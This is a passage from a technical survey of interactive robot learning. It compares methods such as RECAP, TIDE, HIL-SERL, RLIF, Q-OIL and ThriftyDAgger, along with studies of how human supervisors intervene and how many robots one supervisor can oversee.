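Amin and colleagues compared RECAP's tagging with two other ways of using advantages, all trained on the same T-shirt recordings. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) gives good actions more weight in imitation. It reached a reasonable success rate, but the policy was slow. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) directly raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, while limiting how far each update can go. It was stable only with a very tight limit, and with that limit it performed poorly. Neither method improved much on the policy trained on demonstrations, and RECAP had by far the highest throughput.

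The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of tagging. AWR and PPO started from $\pi_{0.6}$, which had no tags in pretraining, while RECAP started from $\pi^*_{0.6}$. PPO also normally collects fresh attempts between small updates, which is impractical on a real robot. In addition, $\pi^*_{0.6}$ generates movements by gradually refining random noise, so the probability of a movement is hard to calculate and PPO had to use an approximation. The result is good evidence that RECAP suits large robot models trained on stored data, but weaker evidence about how the three methods compare in general.

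The conference version adds a test of training only on what people did, without the robot's own attempts. On T-shirts, this worked less well than training on everything. Amin and colleagues found that the relative usefulness of corrections and autonomous attempts varied by task, but using both generally worked best.

#### The collar test

Another experiment aimed to remove one specific mistake. An orange T-shirt was laid flat in a position that often led the earlier policy to fold it with the collar facing down. Raters now counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

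Amin and colleagues present the collar test as learning without any corrections or new demonstrations. However, an appendix to the 2025 paper lists 280 and 378 correction episodes for it, so it is unclear whether the robot managed without them. The T-shirts-and-shorts experiment is better evidence that practice alone can improve a policy, because both the main text and the appendix report that nobody intervened. The collar test still shows how much depends on the people who define success. The earlier policy had not learned to avoid a downward-facing collar, and a stricter success label was enough to make training penalise it.

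#### Tests by other groups

Other researchers have had to build their own versions of RECAP. *RePO-VLA* (2026), which trains robots on deliberately induced mishaps and recoveries, used an open-source reproduction because no official code was available. It therefore tested only the part of RECAP that learns from advantages, without repeated rounds, and drew no conclusion about which method is better.

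Yu and colleagues ran their own version of RECAP on a smaller base model and compared it with their own method. Success rates were 71.7% for RECAP and 96.7% for their method on boxes, 64.4% and 88.9% on laundry, and 43.3% and 76.7% on assembling a magnetic bus. Their method mainly adds the value function's recent predictions as an input to the policy. This helps because two moments in a task can look alike on camera but call for different movements, and a value that has stopped rising indicates that the policy is stuck. Without this input, their method did better than RECAP on boxes, worse on laundry and equally well on the bus. The gap therefore reflects RECAP's missing memory of progress more than its tagging.

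### TIDE: training while the robot works

Amin and colleagues collected data in batches "out of convenience" and suggested continuous training as a next step. Gu, Wei and colleagues took that step in October 2026 with TIDE, a system described in *Training in Deployment*. The robot works, with a person taking over when necessary, while a computer trains the policy. After every five successful attempts, the computer releases an updated policy, which the robot adopts before its next attempt.

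TIDE uses no value function or reward. It records who controlled each action and trains on sequences of 50 actions, about 1.7 seconds of movement. A sequence gets the label "human" if a person supplied all 50 actions and "policy" if the policy did. Training skips mixed sequences. The original demonstrations also get the "human" label. The robot always runs with the "human" label, much as RECAP always runs with the positive tag.

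At the end of each attempt, the operator confirms whether it succeeded, and TIDE discards failures. A successful attempt may still contain mistakes that a person had to repair, but the label lets the network learn from the policy's useful movements without treating its mistakes as human behaviour. Because TIDE skips mixed sequences, no training example begins in the last 1.6 seconds before a takeover, close to the two seconds that Sirius discards. But a correction shorter than 50 actions produces no human sequence, so the policy learns nothing from a quick, precise nudge.

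#### Results and costs

Gu and colleagues tested TIDE on a two-armed robot that inserted a screwdriver bit into a holder, folded a towel, hung a towel on a hanger and packed a metal chain into a box. Each session took less than an hour on eight H100s, including the robot's attempts, the takeovers, the resets and the training, but not the initial training on demonstrations or the final tests. The sessions therefore used under eight chip-hours per task, compared with an average of 200 per round for RECAP, although the models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

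For the screwdriver bit, the session produced 41 successful attempts and 21.6 minutes of recorded movement. A person was in control for 48 seconds, or 3.7% of that time. TIDE draws five sixths of its training examples from the new data, split equally between human and policy sequences. About 42% of the training examples therefore came from those 48 seconds, and each second counted roughly 26 times as much as a second of the policy's own movement, so a few clumsy corrections could considerably harm the trained policy.

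The researchers gave each policy 20 attempts per task without help. TIDE completed more attempts than the initial policy and more than a policy trained on an equal amount of extra demonstrations. Another version collected data for the same length of time with a fixed policy and trained only afterwards. TIDE tied with it on the screwdriver bit, and completed one more attempt on each towel task and two more on the chain. Four extra successes in 80 attempts are too few to show that training during data collection produces a better final policy, but it does provide a better policy during the session. The need for takeovers also fell during the screwdriver session, though this could partly reflect changes in the operator.

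Another test on the screwdriver bit examined the effect of the labels. With two stages per attempt, TIDE completed 80% of the stages (32 of 40), compared with 65% (26) without labels and 67.5% (27) when it used only the human sequences from the session. It makes sense that the full method did best, but the test covered only one task and one session per version.

Yu and colleagues found a much larger benefit from continuous training. With the same starting model, amount of data and number of training steps, frequent updates led to an average success rate across three tasks that was 32.8 percentage points higher than with infrequent updates. In the box task, the policy was updated 16 times instead of twice. Each training step also took 57.8% less time, because the robot didn't have to stop while the computer trained.

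The difference may be because their method depends on a value function, which becomes outdated as the policy changes. When they gave the final policies an older value function, success fell on all three tasks, for example from 96.7% to between 80% and 85% on boxes. TIDE has no value function. Its sessions were also short, so a fixed policy may not have had time to become very outdated.

TIDE keeps training the same network throughout a session, whereas RECAP starts afresh to avoid drift. Drift probably matters little within an hour, but Gu and colleagues did not test whether the policy keeps its skills over longer periods. They also acknowledge that keeping only successful attempts may bias the data.

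TIDE is also limited because it gives hesitant and swift human movements the same label, so its labels don't teach the policy to favor the swift ones. RECAP can label a slow movement negative and a faster one positive, which is how it sped up T-shirt folding without corrections.

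## What people do when they take over: HIL-SERL and the studies that followed

RECAP and TIDE both train the policy to copy human corrections. HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning) instead treats a correction as more experience, whose value depends on what happens next. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to train robot arms on delicate assembly work, mostly within a few hours. In principle, the method can tolerate clumsy corrections, which matters because a later study that measured real corrections found that many were clumsy.

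### How HIL-SERL learns

Training takes place on the real arm, while it works:

1. An operator steers the arm through the task, producing about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else. This takes around five minutes. A computer trains a success classifier on them, which is usually right more than 95% of the time.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The arm practises. It receives a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise. The operator watches and can take over at any moment with a SpaceMouse.
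4. Meanwhile, the computer keeps training the policy and regularly sends the arm an updated version.

The computer keeps two stores of data. The first starts with the demonstrations, and the second collects everything that happens during practice. Corrections go into both, while the policy's own steps go only into the second. Half of each training batch comes from each store. Suppose the first store holds 3,000 steps of demonstrations and 1,000 of corrections, and the second holds the same corrections and 9,000 steps by the policy. Corrections then make up 17.5% of the training data, and each correction step is sampled 3.5 times as often as a step by the policy.

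However, no part of the training makes the policy imitate the operator. If the operator fumbles for three seconds, the value function can assign lower values to those actions because they delay success. With a discount of 1% per step, success after 50 steps is worth 0.61 and success after 100 steps only 0.37, so training favours a policy that finishes faster than the operator.

### Tasks and results

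The arms assembled parts of a computer, a shelf and a car dashboard. They also flipped an object in a pan and used a whip to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each of 12 tasks. The imitation policies it was compared with had an average success rate of 49.7%.

| Task | HIL-SERL training | Imitation success | Time per attempt: imitation / HIL-SERL |
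|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 8.3 s / 4.8 s |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 13.4 s / 6.7 s |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 h | 95% | 7.2 s / 4.2 s |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 h | 41% | 20.3 s / 8.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 9.1 s / 7.2 s |
| Whipping out a Jenga block | 1.25 h | 8% | – |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 3.9 s / 3.8 s |

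Luo and colleagues give the training time as 1 to 2.5 hours, which is true of every task except the timing belt. For most tasks, they trained the imitation policy with HG-DAgger, using the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers. Nobody can usefully take over in the middle of a whip stroke or a flip, so for those two tasks they used behavioural cloning from 50 and 200 demonstrations respectively.

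HIL-SERL also tested how much the corrections contributed. Without demonstrations or corrections, the arm never succeeded on any of the three tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded in 48% of memory-card insertions, no dashboard assemblies and all pan flips. Corrections therefore mattered most where the arm had to keep adjusting to contact with the parts.

With practice, the arms also learned to recover from disturbances. When someone forced a gripper open during the dashboard task, the arm picked up the part again and continued. But the starting positions varied only within a small area, and the researchers did not test the policies in unstructured environments.

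### Short corrections

Luo and colleagues advise operators to make specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, especially early in training. Such takeovers make the value function's estimates too high and can destabilise learning.

When an operator rescues an attempt, the earlier mistakes can look harmless, as with the slipping phone. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) traces this problem to training, because HIL-SERL and similar methods treat every step of a rescued success alike. An operator can reduce the problem by following the advice, but the algorithm doesn't enforce it.

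### Where HIL-SERL stands in 2026

HIL-SERL has become a standard baseline, and its main weakness is slow learning at the start. In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger with their own method on five tasks, including unscrewing a cap and routing two cables. All methods had the same 20 demonstrations and short training schedule. Depending on the task, HIL-SERL succeeded in 0–16.7% of attempts in the final tests, HG-DAgger in 5–86.7%, and ReF-HIL in 91.7–100%. ReF-HIL reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of training.

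HG-DAgger beat HIL-SERL on all five tasks, the reverse of the 2024 result. Both results could be right if imitation learns faster at first and reinforcement learning overtakes it with more practice. Each figure comes from 60 attempts with a finished policy, so it doesn't show how much the outcome would vary between training runs.

ReF-HIL makes two main changes. It learns a separate value function from successful human experience and uses that function's estimates as a floor for the values the policy learns during practice. It also keeps the policy within a region close to actions that people have taken, but lets it choose freely there. With an added penalty for departing from a human-like action inside the region, success on the cable task after 70 minutes was 45%, compared with 90% without the penalty. Each version was trained only once, but the result supports HIL-SERL's approach of not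 making the policy copy people.

HIL-SERL did better in other comparisons. In *UniIntervene* (2026), HIL-SERL averaged 81% success on five tasks, with a person in control 34.3% of the time. Adding an intervention agent raised success to 88% and reduced human control to 14.6%. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the person's takeovers with automatic ones and needs only one demonstration. Its method reached 100% success at least as quickly as HIL-SERL on five of six tasks.

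### RLIF: learning to avoid interruption

HIL-SERL needs a classifier to recognise success, but an earlier method, RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback; Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), uses only the timing of takeovers. RLIF gives the step just before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other step 0, so the agent learns to avoid takeovers.

RLIF is based on the idea that people can recognise a mistake more easily than they can correct it. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision hasn't demonstrated good driving, but the braking is still evidence that the car was doing something wrong. RLIF therefore doesn't require the person to act well, though it does require them to intervene more often when the policy acts badly.

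An agent that only tries to avoid interruption learns to do whatever its supervisor will tolerate. Suppose a robot arm has to insert a peg into a hole, and future rewards lose 1% of their value per step.

| Arm's behaviour | Supervisor's response | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Presses the peg against the rim | Takes over at once | −1 |
| Hovers above the hole | Takes over after 100 steps | −0.37 |
| Hovers above the hole | Never takes over | 0 |
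| Inserts the peg | Never takes over | 0 |

The arm is rewarded more for inserting the peg than for hovering only if the supervisor eventually loses patience with the hovering and takes over.

The theoretical guarantee has the same limit. Let $V^*$ be the best possible total reward, $V_{\text{act}}$ the reward from acting as the supervisor does, and $V_{\text{judge}}$ the reward from the policy that the supervisor uses as a standard when judging the agent. Then the policy $\pi$ that best avoids interruption satisfies

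$$V^*-V_\pi\le\min\{V^*-V_{\text{judge}},\;V^*-V_{\text{act}}\}+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\delta$ is how large a shortcoming the supervisor lets pass, $\epsilon$ measures how often the policy departs from the supervisor's actions or standard, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A clumsy supervisor with high standards can therefore train a good policy. For DAgger, the corresponding bound contains only $V_{\text{act}}$, so a supervisor's good judgement doesn't make up for poor actions.

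#### Good judges who act badly

Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated supervisors that acted poorly but used a separate, better value function to decide when to step in. In the scores below, 100 is the score of a strong reference policy.

| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF, takeovers after bad actions | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
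| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF far outperformed its supervisors when the timing of takeovers was informative. Random timing lowered its score on all three tasks. The score of 75 for hopping with random timing is puzzling, because random penalties contain no information about how to hop. Some of that score may come from the data the agent started with. Simulated supervisors with worse judgement also produced worse policies.

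The method worked with a real person too. In six rounds, or 20 minutes, a robot arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and then succeeded every time. After seven rounds of learning to unfold a cloth, it succeeded 95% of the time. Both tasks had an experienced operator.

Later tests went less well. Xue, An and Yan tested RLIF on a simulated running task in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, using simulated supervisors whose own scores were roughly 40, 60 and 100% of the best. RLIF scored only 21, 16 and 12, so it did worst with the most skilled supervisor. They attribute this to inaccurate value functions, which made the supervisors intervene at the wrong moments. Real supervisors could have the same effect if they also intervene at the wrong moments.

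### Eight supervisors under observation

Simulated supervisors save time but rely on assumptions about people. RLIF's simulated supervisor compares the robot's current action with the one it would take itself and steps in if the difference is large enough. *GAINS* (2026) argues that real interventions, by contrast, are often late, inconsistent or noisy. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, November 2026) measured what supervisors actually did.

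The researchers asked eight people with experience steering robots to supervise a simulated arm as it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL. The 24 training runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 recorded steps, of which people controlled about 40,000. For comparison, the researchers also trained a strong policy and value function for each task, which let them estimate how good any situation or action was, whether a person or the robot had chosen it.

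#### People react to stalled progress

The robot's actions just before takeovers were about as good as its actions at other times, which suggests that people weren't reacting to single bad actions. Over a longer stretch before a takeover, however, the value of the robot's situation had usually stopped rising or started to fall. This was true of all eight participants.

The result makes sense because a person watching a screen can't easily tell whether a gripper has moved two millimetres in the right or wrong direction, but can see a problem after a second or two without progress. The step just before a takeover, which RLIF penalises, may therefore be no worse than the steps around it.

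#### Corrections are worse than demonstrations

The researchers scored each action by estimating how many steps would remain until success after it, then dividing by the number that would remain after the best available action. A score of 1 is perfect, and higher scores are worse. Demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16.

The gap between corrections and demonstrations is more informative than the size of either average score. The score is calculated as if every later action were perfect, so a small movement in the wrong direction adds only a step or two. Two extra steps hardly matter when 50 remain, but they double the score when only two remain. Small errors in the value function also have a large effect near the goal. The averages therefore don't mean that corrections took three times as long as necessary.

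Two other measures suggest the same thing. Over their full length, 83% of takeovers made slower progress than the strong policy would have, and 30% left the robot further from success than when they began. The person's action was better than the robot's in 52% of corrections for the least effective participant, which is little better than chance, and in 70% for the most effective.

This is a problem for methods that treat corrections as reliably good, including RECAP, which automatically tags them as positive. Amin and colleagues used real robots and expert operators, who may have given better corrections. But the people in this study also knew how to steer a robot and had simplified controls without rotation.

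#### People and policies choose different strategies

By the end of training, the policy's actions differed from those people had taken in the same situations, and the value function assigned the policy's actions values at least as high. Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned a different solution from the one people used. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left and the policy from the right, both successfully. Training the policy to copy such a correction could leave it split between the two grasps. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because a policy's actions may also differ from a correction when the correction was bad.

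The study is also limited because the arm's starting position and the goal were fixed. The robot was simulated and couldn't break anything, so participants could safely wait before reacting. Someone supervising a real arm next to a glass might react to a single dangerous movement.

### A model that waits for progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the first finding into a simulated supervisor. At each step $t$, it measures progress over the last $k$ steps as

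$$\Delta_t=V_t-V_{t-k},$$

where $V_t$ is the value of the situation at step $t$. If $\Delta_t$ is below a threshold $\delta$, the simulated supervisor intervenes with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise with a lower probability $\beta$, so the timing is partly random. Fitting the model to the human data gave a window of nine steps and a threshold of −0.158. The threshold is negative, so the model reacts mainly to lost progress. With a discount of 1% per step, a robot 50 steps from success would have to fall back to about 80 steps away to reach it. The finding that people step in when progress "stalls" may therefore owe a lot to moments when the robot was visibly going backwards.

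The researchers tested how well the model predicted takeovers in data they hadn't used to fit it.

| Simulated supervisor | Correct when predicting human control | Share of human control predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Single bad actions | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The progress model did best, but more than four out of five of its predictions that a person would be in control were wrong. It captures a tendency, but a robot couldn't use it to predict when its supervisor is about to step in.

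It may still be useful for comparing learning algorithms. Four people supervised training with six algorithms on two tasks, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by final success rate. Simulated training with the progress model produced the same ranking (a rank correlation of 1.0). The other two simulated supervisors changed the order. HG-DAgger did better with the one that reacts to single bad actions, and HIL-SERL did better with the random one.

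Two random orderings of six algorithms would match exactly with a probability of 1 in 720, so the agreement is unlikely to be chance. But two of the six were versions of the researchers' own method, and the human ranking came from four people. Adding a seventh algorithm, or slightly different results among close competitors, could mean the rankings no longer match. There is a stronger case for the warning about older simulations, that an algorithm can look good in them because the simulated supervisor behaves as its designers expected.

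### Why a bonus can reward mistakes

Q-OIL (Q-Optimistic Intervention Learning) uses human corrections to guide exploration. Each step under human control receives a small bonus, 0.025 in most of the experiments, on top of the reward for success. This makes the policy more likely to try what the person did, but if another action leads to success sooner, the policy can learn to take that action instead.

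The obvious way to add a bonus would have a bad side effect. Reinforcement learning passes value backwards from each step to the one before, so the bonus for a correction would also raise the value of the mistake that led to it. Suppose an arm can insert a part cleanly and finish 20 steps later, or jam it. If it jams, a person spends ten steps freeing it, and success comes 31 steps after the jam. With a discount of 1% per step, the values are:

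| Action | Value from success | Value from bonuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert cleanly | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Jam and receive help | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.97 |

If the actions before an intervention are credited with the full bonuses, jamming appears more valuable than doing the job properly, and the policy learns to trigger help by jamming. A longer intervention would make this worse because it would earn more bonuses.

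Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, networks that estimate the value of an action. The task critic learns only from success. The optimistic critic adds the bonus for the current step, but takes the value of everything afterwards from the task critic:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'),$$
$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+b+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a').$$

Here $r$ is the reward for success, $b$ is the bonus if a person was in control and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next situation, and $a'$ is the action the policy would take there. The policy follows the optimistic critic. In the example, jamming is worth only 0.73, because the robot was in control when it jammed and the later bonuses don't add to the value of that step. The actions in the correction each gain 0.025. Training also includes a weak imitation term for corrections, which speeds up learning.

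The researchers showed the danger in a simple navigation task on a 20-by-20 grid. With a single critic, the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck before reaching the goal. With two critics, values rose steadily towards the goal and the agent reached it. In simulated arm tasks, Q-OIL worked with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas the single-critic version failed with large bonuses.

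As takeovers become rarer, corrections gradually make up a smaller share of the stored data, and the bonus has less influence. If people control 20% of the first 10,000 steps and none of the next 10,000, corrections still make up 10% of the stored data.

#### Results

With four human supervisors on two simulated tasks, Q-OIL did better than every method it was compared with and needed fewer takeovers. HIL-SERL and RLIF did not learn the tasks in the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available. On three tasks with a real robot arm, Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10–50% higher than other methods', with almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all the training on these tasks.

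The researchers also used Q-OIL to refine a large pretrained model on two tasks for a two-armed robot. The comparison method combined reinforcement learning with imitation of corrections but had no bonus.

| Task | Success: comparison / Q-OIL | Human control during training: comparison / Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% / 50% | 25.2% / 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% / 70% | 23.8% / 10.7% |

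The backpack result comes from 30 test attempts and the coffee result from only 10. In a separate simulation with perfect corrections, most methods learned well and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's advantage was largest when the corrections were poor, as one would expect from the study of human supervisors.

### When help comes late

If people wait for progress to stall, their corrections start late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, October 2026) examined how late corrections affect a policy. If a supervisor waits until a robot has almost hit a tree, the corrections show how to avoid a tree at the last moment but not how to stay on the path.

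They measured the effect with a simulated humanoid supervised by a computer program. With the same amount of correction data, HG-DAgger scored 4,165 when takeovers came promptly, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long delays. Long delays lowered the score by about a fifth.

Their remedy, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), asks supervisors how late they were. People choose one of four levels:

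1. The agent had made a minor mistake.
2. It was about to crash within ten steps, had slowed down a lot or had missed a clear opportunity.
3. It was in a critical state and needed immediate help.
4. It had already crashed, or the takeover came too late to save it.

A computer uses these levels to learn a score for how bad each action is by comparing stretches of behaviour. Suppose a patient supervisor, who tolerates anything below level 3, took over during one stretch, while an alert supervisor, who reacts at level 1, watched another and did nothing. The first stretch must have been worse. If instead the alert supervisor took over and the patient one did not, either stretch could be the worse one, so training doesn't treat either as worse. The policy then learns to imitate the corrections and to avoid actions with bad scores, including actions well before the takeover.

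With long delays, LfDI scored 3,863 on the humanoid task, recovering about 63% of the loss. The standard deviations were around 300 points, so the size of the recovery is uncertain.

The effect was clearer in simulated highway driving with human supervisors. HG-DAgger crashed or left the road in 85% of drives, LfDI in 34%, and EIL, which learns from a short window before each takeover, in all of them. When supervisors react late, that window doesn't reliably show where the mistake happened. LfDI's rate rose to 58% when rough estimates of the supervisors' delay replaced their own answers, so the method depends on people knowing how late they were.

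Gains were smaller elsewhere. On a roundabout, the rate fell from 36% to 24%. At an intersection, it fell from 45% to 40%, and the share of completed turns did not improve. Zhu and colleagues also noticed that supervisors often intervened late even when they had not been told to wait. Some failed to react in time, while others saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the policy would recover.

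### Letting software choose the moment

Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy (AGSA), the method that Xue and colleagues propose, takes the timing of takeovers away from the person. A second program, the gating agent, decides when to ask for help. The person then has three jobs:

1. They judge whether the request was justified.
2. They control the agent for a few steps, usually four.
3. They say whether this takeover went better than their previous one.

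The gating agent learns from both judgements. The learner receives a reward of −1 for the step before each switch to human control and 0 for its other steps, as in RLIF, but it never trains on the person's actions. It therefore won't copy a clumsy correction, although the correction can still leave it in a bad position. The method assumes that people can judge a request or compare two takeovers more reliably than they can drive.

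The researchers tested this with students who had little or no experience of the driving simulator. They added random control delays and speed changes to make good corrections harder. On unfamiliar roads, AGSA's policy completed 40% of drives, compared with 19% for RLIF. AGSA needed people for 7,900 training steps, while RLIF needed someone to watch all 20,000. Participants rated the concentration required at 1.6 out of 5 for AGSA and 4.7 for RLIF, and their stress at 2.0 and 4.3.

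A policy that fails in 60% of drives is still far from usable. AGSA's policy also averaged 5.8 safety violations per test drive, compared with 3.9 for RLIF's, though this may partly be because it drove further. In simulated tests, extending takeovers from four steps to ten lowered the score on one task from 94 to 31. HIL-SERL had also recommended short takeovers, but for a different reason.

In AGSA, people give feedback only on the gating agent's requests for help. If the agent misses a danger and doesn't ask, no one marks that as a mistake.

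## One supervisor and many robots

A supervisor spends far more time watching a robot than correcting it. In TIDE's screwdriver session, the supervisor steered for less than 4% of the recorded movement. If robots could call for help at the right moments, one person could in principle supervise many of them. HG-DAgger, Sirius and HIL-SERL don't allow this, because they rely on a person to notice that something is going wrong.

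People are also poorly suited to constant watching. Psychologists have studied vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events, since the Second World War, when radar operators needed to catch signals even late in a watch. Better policies make the supervisor's job harder because failures become rarer. If a robot fails once in 200 attempts and each attempt takes three minutes, the supervisor must catch one failure every ten hours on average. A missed failure can also spoil the training data, since Sirius treats most of what the robot does without a takeover as behaviour to copy.

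### Robots that request help

In robot-gated methods, software decides when to hand control to a person. An early example, SafeDAgger, trains a classifier to predict whether the robot's next action would differ from the person's by more than a set amount. If so, the person takes over until the classifier predicts agreement again. The classifier often predicts agreement too early, so control passes back and forth and the person is called for only a movement or two at a time.

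Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, include these switches in the supervisor's burden:

$$B = L\,C + D,$$

where $C$ is the number of switches of control, $D$ the number of actions the person performs, and $L$ the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 switches and cost $20L+20$. Two takeovers of ten actions each cost $4L+20$. If putting down other work and getting to the robot takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40.

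LazyDAgger therefore aims for fewer, longer takeovers. While the person is in control, the software compares the policy's proposed action with the person's action, so it no longer has to predict the difference. It returns control to the policy only when the difference falls below a second, stricter threshold. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 avoids constant switching in the same way. During training, LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the person's actions so that the corrections cover more situations.

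In three simulated walking and running tasks, with a program as the supervisor, LazyDAgger switched control between robot and supervisor 46–79% less often than SafeDAgger. In a separate test, a real robot had to smooth, align and fold a cloth, with a person available to help but no further training. The robot succeeded in eight of ten trials under LazyDAgger's rules and two of ten under SafeDAgger's. LazyDAgger required more actions from the person (43 instead of 34) but fewer switches (21 instead of 53).

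#### Novelty, risk and a budget

A difference between two actions doesn't always matter. A gripper can take many paths through empty air, but it has little room for error when threading a ring over a peg. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore use two other signals to decide when to request help:

- Novelty is high when the robot is in an unfamiliar situation. As in HG-DAgger, the measure is how much several networks disagree, each trained here on a different random sample of the human data.
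- Risk is high when the robot is unlikely to finish, even in a familiar situation. It equals $1-Q(s,a)$, where $Q$ estimates the chance of reaching the goal, with a discount for taking longer.

The supervisor sets a budget, such as requests for help on 1% of steps. The software then sets one threshold for novelty and another for risk so that 1% of the situations the robot has visited exceed each. Because either signal can trigger a request, the total can approach 2%. In a simulated ring-and-peg task, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. The budget does not limit how long each takeover lasts.

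After training on this task, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts without help, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. Without either novelty or risk, the figure fell to 49. However, people performed about twice as many actions per successful training episode under ThriftyDAgger as under HG-DAgger, which may explain part of its lead.

Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. Between requests, the participants played a card-matching game. With HG-DAgger, they skipped the game and watched all three robots continuously.

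| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Robot successes | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Participants achieved more with ThriftyDAgger while playing cards than with HG-DAgger while doing nothing but watching. They also reported less frustration and mental effort with ThriftyDAgger. But each session lasted only 350 time steps, so the study tested how well people divide their attention rather than how alert they stay over a working day.

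### Predicting trouble before it happens

Risk estimates usually need examples of failure, which are costly to collect once a robot is doing real work. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, extended Sirius with a monitor that learns from takeovers instead. Runtime monitoring means checking a policy for errors while it runs. This monitor is model-based, which means that it uses a learned model to predict what will happen next:

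1. At each step, the monitor simulates 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, with the policy choosing the actions. It predicts a compressed description of the scene instead of full images.
2. It measures how far these futures are from the nearest situation in the human demonstrations. If they are too far away, it calls a person.
3. Otherwise, a classifier judges whether the futures resemble the moments just before past takeovers. The monitor calls a person if at least five of the last ten checks predict a failure.

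The person who answers the call watches the robot and decides whether to take over. By the third round with the new monitor, the robot and person together succeeded in 100% and 98.7% of attempts at two simulated tasks, and in 92.5% and 82.9% at two real ones. With ThriftyDAgger and a similar number of takeovers, they succeeded in 88.1% and 77.5% of attempts at the simulated tasks, and in 57.5% and 70.0% at the real ones. The new monitor had an advantage, though, because a person watched the robot throughout its first round.

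Liu and colleagues also compared the moments the monitor flagged with those that people labelled as failures. On a scale where 1 means perfect overlap, the monitor scored between 0.21 and 0.32 on the four tasks, and ThriftyDAgger scored between 0.04 and 0.20. Even the better method's flags therefore often differed from people's labels.

### When the robot doesn't call

A policy can be wrong without triggering any of these signals. Both of LazyDAgger's failures in the cloth trials happened because the robot didn't request help, even though its action was far from what the person would have done. ThriftyDAgger's networks all learn from the same demonstrations, so they can all output the same wrong action. A monitor trained on takeovers may classify a mistake as normal if earlier supervisors never noticed it.

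Such failures are also hard to find afterwards. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts, of which 50 would fail without help. The monitor flags 45 of these and raises 100 false alarms. The supervisor answers 145 calls, most of them needless, and the other five failures are among the 855 attempts without a call. Someone would have to review about 385 of those attempts, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five.

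### Twenty robots and one person

Even with a perfect monitor, the supervisor's time limits how many robots one person can help. Suppose 20 robots each need help once every ten minutes, and each request takes 45 seconds. This creates 15 minutes of work for every ten minutes that pass. At this rate, one person can handle at most 13 robots, and only if their requests never overlap.

If robots stop while they wait, the queue eventually stops growing. The supervisor works without a break and gets back to each robot every 15 minutes. Each robot then works for ten minutes and spends the other five waiting or receiving help, so about a third of the fleet is standing still at any time. A robot can pause that long while folding a towel, but some tasks, such as pouring a drink, can't be interrupted.

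When requests arrive at random times, waits become long well before the supervisor reaches full capacity. With ten robots, the supervisor is busy 75% of the time, and a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of a little over a minute. With 12 robots, the supervisor is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is more than three minutes. If each robot needed help only once every 20 minutes, one supervisor could manage all 20 robots and still be free a quarter of the time, so it is important for the robots to learn from each request.

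### Sixteen robots and one policy

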